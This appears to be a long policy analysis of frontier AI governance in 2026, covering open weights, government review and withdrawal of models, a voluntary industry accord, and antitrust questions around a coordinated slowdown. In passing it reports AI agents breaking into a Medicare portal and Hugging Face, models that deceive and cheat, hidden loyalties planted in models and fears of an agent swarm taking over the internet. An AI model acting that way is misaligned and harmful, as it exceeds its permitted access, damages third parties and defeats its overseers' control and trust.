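Opponents of Big Tech disagree about whether open weights spread power. Mozilla, which began as a challenge to Microsoft's control of the web browser, signed the letter that Microsoft helped to lead. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West would probably welcome the project but deny that even many such projects could threaten the owners of the data centres. Both views can be right, because people can gain control over their own tools without gaining any over Google.

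AI safety researchers are divided as well. EleutherAI, which publishes open models and studies how they work, signed the letter, and so did Goodfire, a company that tries to explain models' internal workings. Their research is much easier when anyone can examine the weights. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Researchers who mainly fear a dictator have a further reason to want strong AI to be widely available, but those who mainly fear an engineered pandemic have reason to want access restricted.

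A closed developer can follow Forethought's advice to share some abilities widely and restrict others, because it can give different customers different services. An open developer publishes all of a model's abilities at once, so it has to remove the dangerous ones first. Moonshot tried to do this, but its released model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks. Better removal methods would settle much of the argument among safety researchers. They would not answer the objection from Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, because even a harmless model needs chips to run on.

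## Whether government oversight of frontier AI spreads power or gathers it

A government is the obvious candidate to enforce limits on what AI companies may release. But officials who can stop Larkfield, the invented AI company, from releasing a dangerous model can also block a safe one that they dislike. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single day, without publishing any test that the models had failed.

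### Four kinds of central control

Proposals for "centralised" oversight give very different powers to different people. Under safety rules, the mildest form, a regulator can make AI companies test their models, guard the weights and report accidents, but the companies still decide what to release. Under a licensing system, companies need permission before releasing a model, or officials can order them to withdraw one. In a single national project, the government merges the companies or directs them all, and decides what they build. Governments could also agree on international limits and inspect each other's data centres, or build advanced AI together.

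| Arrangement | Who gains power | What they could do with it | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | A regulator | Inspect companies and fine them | Courts, the legislature and companies that appeal |
| Licences or power to block releases | The officials who judge models | Delay or stop a release | Courts, if the law sets standards that a judge can apply |
| One national project | The head of government and the project's managers | Use the most capable AI before anyone else | Very few people, since nobody outside has comparable AI |
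| International agreement | The governments of the leading countries | Limit development and inspect one another | Other members, if they can detect cheating |

A national project would be much more useful than licensing to someone planning a power grab, because whoever ran it could use its model to hack an opponent's computers. An official who can only refuse a licence could ruin Larkfield but couldn't use its model that way. Licensing is more open to favouritism. A president could approve a model from a company that supports him and delay a competitor's until its customers had gone elsewhere.

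### What central control could achieve

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously asked governments mainly for transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He changed his position after he saw from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at hacking, that some of the dangers had arrived.

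Under his plan, independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to guard against favouritism. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

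A law like this would reduce the competitive pressure to cut back on safety. A company with thin profits can't afford extra tests that its rivals skip, but if every company has to pay for the tests, they can all raise their prices.

Amodei's company could easily afford the tests, and AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing can become a "moat" that protects established companies from new ones. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half for one that brings in $40 million. The compute threshold removes much of this problem, because a company that small would rarely train a model large enough to need testing. The cost would matter more to a company just below the threshold that wanted to catch up with the leaders.

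One country's rules can't stop a race with another country. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, therefore proposed a "verified slowdown" between the US and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret, and they would be open about everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

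This plan would centralise decisions about the speed of AI development while spreading the ability to build AI. It would also be hard for governments to carry out, because the deal would have to survive at least three American presidential elections before 2040 and each side would need to believe that the other had no hidden data centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

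Amodei instead proposes an international coalition of democracies that would share chips and defences, deny chips to their adversaries, and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition might restrain its members, but it would deliberately give them far more power than the countries outside it. The AI Futures Project's plan, by contrast, needs China in the agreement from the start.

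### Why Forethought doubts a single project

Some people would go further and combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a rough research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought's best guess was that centralising would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though Forethought was very uncertain about this.

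Merging the companies would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The project could pool the companies' chips and build a longer lead, which would let it pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. An American government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

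Security has a similar trade-off. If five companies each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought notes that the government could instead require strong security at every company and gain some of the benefit without a merger.

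The argument about power counts more clearly against a merger. Suppose Larkfield hides a loyalty to its founders in a model, and four rivals examine it. If each has an independent 30% chance of finding the loyalty, there is a 76% chance that at least one does. Real rivals use similar methods and might all miss the same thing, so the true figure would be lower. But after a merger, no outside company would have both the skill and the motive to look, and the inspectors inside might answer to the person who wanted the hidden loyalty.

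Competing companies also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives other people access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best model to itself. Forethought suggests that many companies might adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and that the law could forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But the government would have chosen these protections itself, and once it had the AI it could drop them more easily than a company that needs customers to survive could stop selling access.

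Forethought's objections apply much less to a regulator that leaves several companies in business. Licensing falls in between because the companies remain separate, but, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out, a government that controls when they can earn money from a model can demand concessions from all of them. A president who could make every company accept the same secret instruction would remove some of the protection that comes from having rival companies.

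An international project would give other governments a say. In January 2026, Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a collection of papers and notes on the idea. One possible model, which Forethought also discusses on its podcast, is Intelsat, a US-led consortium of countries that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Members' votes depended on how much they invested.

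Suppose the US has 55% of the votes in a project like this. If decisions need only a simple majority, its partners can't block any of them. If important decisions need two thirds, the US has to win over partners with about another 12%. But the location of the data centres could matter more than the votes. If they were all in the US, a president who lost a vote could send soldiers to take them over.

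### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government's first step looked much milder. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Their developers could volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

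The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. It also says, as executive orders usually do, that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company couldn't use the statement about licences to challenge officials who ignored it.

Experts immediately disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it could become a workable system but should have made participation mandatory. Another article, in Just Security, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

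Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department stopped a release another way, by using existing export controls, meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic employees who weren't American citizens. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

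At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman announced as "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared a wider launch by 8 July, and argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the initial request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

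Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the left-leaning think tank, published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on the legal website Lawfare in October. Its headline also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's two articles are not independent evidence for each other, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of approval.

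Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the government approves model releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A White House official later told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Lutnick's description fits the events better, because a company that can't sell its model until officials are satisfied needs their approval.

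It is harder to say whether the officials had a good reason. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, cites national security concerns and a disagreement over a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests retaliation, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The restrictions on OpenAI are evidence that retaliation was not the whole explanation, though OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

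Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without a published standard or a detailed explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it was an emergency measure or motivated by a grudge. Even if the officials were right, the next developer doesn't know what it has to fix. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

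### A rulebook for the companies only

In August, officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House said it would not publish the framework. According to Conner, it was still unpublished on 13 October.

According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose risks to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials would conduct the review instead of a single agency. Open models are exempt, so it wouldn't cover the Chinese models that any American can download.

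During the review, companies would have to store the model securely, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Safety researchers could welcome these rules, because they fear that a chief executive might secretly keep the most powerful AI for himself. But the review would also give officials up to 30 days with a model that few other people could use. The June order mentions restrictions on how the government may use such models, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check how strict those restrictions are.

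Conner warns that the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. There is no evidence that it has done this, but under secret rules the Democrats might never learn that their opponents had a better model for planning a campaign.

Secrecy also gives large companies a chance to shape the rules unobserved. Only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. According to the AI Now Institute, its senior fellow Aya Ibrahim told a news outlet that the public can't judge the tests or see which organisations helped to write the framework.

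The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of its review process secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and criminals might learn which attacks worry officials. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who makes the decision, which dangers count, how long a review may last and how to appeal.

### The accord of 29 September

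The administration next asked much less of the companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the reports. They also agreed to designate a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI.

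Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, as *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. According to the accord's text, some of the steps might later become law.

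Outside audits could reveal a hidden loyalty or a weak safeguard. But according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, no public authority under the accord receives the auditor's report or can punish a company for what the auditor finds. If Larkfield's AI auditor found something terrible, the accord would let the board keep it quiet. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law makes listed companies publish audited accounts and punishes those that falsify them.

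In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A company that waits weeks to tell a government about such a break-in may also be slow to tell the public about a bad audit.

In June, officials had great power over the companies and little duty to explain how they used it. September's arrangement had the opposite weakness, because the companies promised to inspect themselves and the president gained only an informal role as their supervisor. Neither arrangement gave much power to courts, Congress or the public.

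### Where the two groups disagree

Critics of Big Tech mostly want binding public rules, because they expect the companies to weaken any rules they help to write. OpenAI has offered Congress its own framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would copy existing and pending state AI laws into federal law, strengthen the federal centre that tests models, and then override the states. The first two parts might improve safety. But if the federal rules later proved too weak, California couldn't tighten them, and the companies would have only one legislature to lobby.

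Safety researchers disagree more about the state. Those who expect superintelligence to escape human control will want a government that can stop every company, and may accept the risk that a president abuses that power. Researchers will worry more about the president if they expect AI to obey its owners, since governments already command armies and police. The Forethought newsletter's estimates support the second worry, because they put more of the risk on heads of government than on company bosses.

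People can hold both worries and still want regulation. Amodei writes that he doubts either governments or companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, and he wants checks on both. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the safety groups that fought the ban on state AI laws, attacked the framework because the public couldn't see it. These positions are close to Ibrahim's, though she trusts the companies' account of what their models can do much less.

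Leaving the decisions to careful companies doesn't solve the problem either. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, takes the danger of AI-made biological weapons seriously but objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the best models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives the example of Anthropic, which had a policy under which it could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to make it.

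Anthropic's users can switch to a rival more easily than they can leave their government's jurisdiction, but they can't vote out the company's board the way voters can remove a government. Whether the company or the government is easier to restrain therefore depends on how well elections, courts and competition are working at the time. A country with honest courts and one dominant AI company has more reason to strengthen its regulator than a country with five AI companies and a president who ignores judges.

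### Safeguards that both groups could accept

Several safeguards would restrain both companies and officials. AI ethics and AI safety advocates could support them without agreeing on whether fraud software or superintelligence is the bigger danger.

| Safeguard | What it would have meant in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published rules | The White House reveals who judges models, for which dangers and for how long, but keeps the test questions secret |
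| Court review | A judge examines the ban on Anthropic's models soon after it begins |
| Legislative oversight | Congress questions officials about the ban and can overturn it |
| Mandatory incident reports | OpenAI has to tell a public authority about the Medicare breach within days |
| Limits on government use | Officials can test an unreleased model but can't use it against political opponents |

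Many of these ideas already have supporters. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Nolan reports that Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency rather than the national security agencies to oversee frontier AI. The think tank LawAI wants mandatory incident reports and government power to investigate serious incidents.

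Court review has to be quick to be useful, but the government can't always wait for a judge in an emergency. One solution would be temporary bans. For example, if the government could block a model for only 14 days without a judge's approval, it would have had to justify its ban on Anthropic's models by 26 June or lift it. The judge might still accept weak evidence, since courts often defer to officials on national security, but officials who know they will have to give reasons have a motive to find good ones.

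Licensing rules could also protect speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says any system for licensing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. Such protections would make it harder for a president to withhold a model's licence until it stopped criticising him.

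Limits on how the government itself uses AI matter most to safety researchers who fear a coup. Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including by the police. Abroad, he would subject such weapons to checks by courts, legislation and senior officers rather than let them carry out any order they receive. He would also stop the government from buying people's data in bulk to spy on them.

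Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would directly help the people critics worry about. A Michigan resident accused of benefit fraud could have used it to prepare a defence almost as cheaply as the state had made the accusation. But because even a very capable AI can't refute evidence it hasn't seen, the resident would also have needed the state's data, along with a right to a hearing.

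LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the Senate approve the government's largest uses of AI. The Senate now confirms senior officials but not every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited damage, but an AI system could eventually do the work of a whole ministry. In the invented country where automation reduces the state's workforce from 200,000 people to 2,000, a vote before the change would give legislators a chance to stop it while the army and the ministries still needed people who could refuse orders. The vote would achieve little if the president's party controlled the legislature and did as he asked, so the courts and the limits on weapons would still be necessary.

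## Competition law and a joint slowdown

Critics of Big Tech and AI safety researchers disagree sharply about competition between AI companies. Many critics want the companies to compete harder and cooperate less, because rivals who cooperate often do so at their customers' expense. Many safety researchers think competition makes the companies reckless, and want the leading ones to slow down together. But an agreement between rivals to slow down closely resembles the deals that competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists to prevent.

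### Why two careful companies might still race

Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, has one serious rival, Northgate. Each can rush out its next model or spend an extra year testing it. The table shows each company's expected profit, allowing for the cost of accidents.

| | Northgate slows down | Northgate races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield slows down | $10 billion each | Larkfield $3 billion, Northgate $13 billion |
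| Larkfield races | Larkfield $13 billion, Northgate $3 billion | $6 billion each |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But if Northgate slows down, Larkfield can earn $13 billion by racing instead of $10 billion by slowing down too. If Northgate races, Larkfield earns $6 billion by racing and only $3 billion by slowing down. Larkfield therefore earns $3 billion more by racing, whatever Northgate does. Northgate has the same incentive, so both companies race.

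Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. He gives the 2023 pause letter as an example. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

The table leaves out everyone except the two companies. An accident that costs Larkfield $1 billion might cost the public $100 billion, so the public has a stronger reason than either company to want a slowdown.

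The outcome also depends on how dangerous racing is for the racer. If the risk of a disaster cut the profit from racing while the other company slows down to $9 billion, Larkfield would do best to slow down whenever Northgate did, and the two would only need a reliable way to check on each other. Anthropic described its own position in roughly these terms in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If the original figures are more accurate, someone also has to punish a company that breaks the agreement.

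### How the same agreement could hurt customers

When Northgate releases a better model, Larkfield normally has to cut the price of its old one. Suppose a hospital pays Larkfield $1 million a year and expects to pay $500,000 after Northgate's next release. If the two companies agree to delay their models for a year, the hospital pays an extra $500,000. With 4,000 customers like this, Larkfield would make an extra $2 billion.

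That would be half of the $4 billion that each company gains when both slow down. The other half might come from fewer accidents and lower spending on research. A judge who saw only the total couldn't tell how much came from preventing accidents and how much from overcharging hospitals. The executives might not know either, and could sincerely believe in a safety measure that also raised their profits.

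A slowdown would also give a start-up time to catch up, which would be good for customers but would give Larkfield and Northgate a reason to extend their agreement to others. They could ask cloud companies not to rent chips to developers who haven't signed. Or they could set up a committee of their own staff to decide which models are safe, so that the start-up would have to ask its two biggest competitors for permission to release a product.

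### What breaking up the companies would do to safety

The critics' best-developed plan for more competition is *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), a roadmap that the Open Markets Institute later contributed to the People's AI Action Plan. Under this plan, governments would block mergers and cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition. They would also make dominant companies sell computing power to everyone on fair terms and make it easier for customers to switch providers.

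They would break up some companies too. Governments could make Big Tech companies sell their cloud businesses, so that the companies could no longer favour their own AI models over those of other cloud customers. Governments could also separate AI models from operating systems, and chips from cloud computing. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* adds that model developers might have to stay out of related AI markets, such as applications, and that chip designers might have to stop investing in AI developers.

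Von Thun and Hanley prefer break-ups to promises of good behaviour, which are hard to monitor and easy to evade. In 2013, for example, Microsoft paid a €561 million fine for breaking its promise to European regulators to offer users a choice of web browsers.

Their roadmap is about competition and says little about catastrophic accidents, but each remedy would probably affect those too.

| Remedy | How it could make AI safer | How it could make AI more dangerous |
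|---|---|---|
| Block mergers | More independent companies can look for flaws and hidden loyalties in each other's models | More companies race |
| Cancel exclusive partnerships | A developer can refuse a partner's demand for a quick release | A developer that loses its partner's money may rush to earn more |
| Separate cloud from models | Cloud companies can report dangerous training without reporting themselves | Developers lose the profits of a rich parent company |
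| Separate models from applications | A developer has no product of its own to rush a model into | Developers may see less of how people misuse their models |

Separating cloud businesses from AI developers could help safety researchers enforce a slowdown. If a government limited how much compute a developer could use for one model, cloud companies would be well placed to spot violations. Google runs a cloud business and develops its own models, so it would have to report its own violations. A separate cloud company would have no model to protect, though it would still earn more when its customers used more chips.

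Blocking mergers is the most awkward part of competition law for safety researchers. Those who fear a power grab have good reason to want several strong companies, while those who fear a careless race might prefer two of the companies to merge and stop competing. Corrigan makes a safety argument for competition in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warning that without it American AI could become a "digital monoculture" and leave the country less resilient to technological surprises. If every hospital used the same model, one flaw could disable them all. But competing models might share the flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways.

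Competition cases also take a long time. The European Commission spent seven years investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service, and the appeals lasted until 2024. If the cost of matching an AI model keeps halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion at the start of a seven-year case could be matched for about $700,000 by the end. Von Thun and Hanley therefore want more use of laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bans certain practices by dominant platforms in advance. In 2024, though, the act did not list AI models among the services it could cover.

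Private lawsuits are not a dependable substitute. In a case brought by ChatGPT users, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim over Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Barnett (2026) sees "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage" in generative AI. Intervening early could break up a market that would have stayed competitive, but customers may have no alternatives left by the time a late intervention arrives.

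### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

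Signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,171 by 29 July. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

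He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

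1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult.
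3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second more believable. In the example above, Larkfield would be foolish to slow down on Northgate's word alone, but might slow down if evaluators inside Northgate could confirm that Northgate had done the same.

### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but doesn't trust him to design the rules. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive warned about the race. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

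Karpf's main objection is that evaluators without legal authority will end up serving the companies they inspect. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

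He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning $80,000 would work beside equally skilled people earning five times as much, and might soon apply to join them, which is a reason not to embarrass the company. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators as much as Anthropic's staff earn, the evaluators would instead depend on those backers for their income.

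Karpf is right that voluntary inspection is weak, but he overstates how much Amodei relies on it. Amodei had already called on governments to require every frontier company to take the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

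Legal authority would still not solve the problem of pay. Bank supervisors had legal powers before the 2008 financial crisis and missed much of what was going wrong. A public body could charge all frontier companies a fee, use it to pay evaluators well, and bar them for, say, two years from taking a job with a company they had inspected. It could also move evaluators between companies, so that nobody spent years in Larkfield's office.

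### What American law already allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' motives. Felstead warns that a joint pause might count as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

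Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them.

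The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour | Low, if they don't discuss prices or release dates | Small |
| Each company decides independently whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, unless they all pause |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Medium | Potentially large |
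| Companies promise one another to pause | High | Large, if they can detect cheating |
| A law orders every company to stop at a set danger level | Very low | Large, if the government enforces it |

The shared auditor comes from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If Larkfield's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, Larkfield would stop work on it and Northgate would stop work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. The separate contracts make the arrangement easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test would still reduce the other's output.

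Felstead points out that companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to make a pause work, but that these terms would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague understanding between Larkfield and Northgate would be safer in court but would do almost nothing to keep them from racing.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that slow down for safety need special protection. Most of the answers, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from government agencies. Two suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

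One expert said that industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that if agencies could excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they could do the same for many other social goals. A business lobby chose these experts and published their answers anonymously, so the exchange is a poor guide to what lawyers in general think. Still, even the lobby's own panel showed little enthusiasm for an exemption.

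In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the law firm partner Evan Miller also says that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. So present law probably allows AI companies to share safety research and warn one another about dangerous models. It gives them much less protection if they agree to delay products, and few of the Chamber's experts seemed to want that to change.

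Some companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear an investigation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this fear could discourage joint testing that would clearly benefit the public. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, he suggested that Congress could copy an existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would protect a warning from Larkfield to Northgate about a dangerous model, but not an agreement between them on when to release their next models.

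### The lawsuit and the fight over an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California.

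The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake.

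An essay and a friendly reply are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives often comment on each other's ideas. Lehane's statement is more damaging, but the companies may have a good defence if they were comparing safety tests. They probably don't have one if they were settling release dates. News reports from September describe only the filing of the suit, not a ruling.

The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, which shows why a company's lawyers might advise against even a well-meant pause. If a jury found that a slowdown had kept a chatbot subscription $5 a month too expensive for a year, each subscriber would have lost $60 and could recover $180. For 10 million subscribers, damages would total $1.8 billion.

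Government guidance would not remove this danger. A letter from the Justice Department can reassure a company about the department's plans, but it can't stop consumers from suing, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions. These limits are the best argument for some kind of statutory protection.

The companies have sought such protection, and OpenAI raised the antitrust question with Congress in September. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier that year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But according to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the consumers sued.

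In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

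Whether an exemption would protect the leaders from competition depends on whom the agreement binds. If Larkfield and Northgate pause for six months while a follower four months behind keeps working, the follower will catch up with both, so the pause would not protect their lead. But if the leaders can also bind the follower, or decide which safety tests it has to pass, the administration's charge is fair. A waiver for safety conversations would give the leaders little power over newcomers, but a broad exemption for coordinated slowdowns could give them a lot.

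Some leading critics of monopoly reject any exemption. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that an AI cartel could escape the usual pressure from lawsuits. She wants to strengthen the laws that make companies pay for harm, and to let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce them. If one enforcer came under the industry's influence, others could still act.

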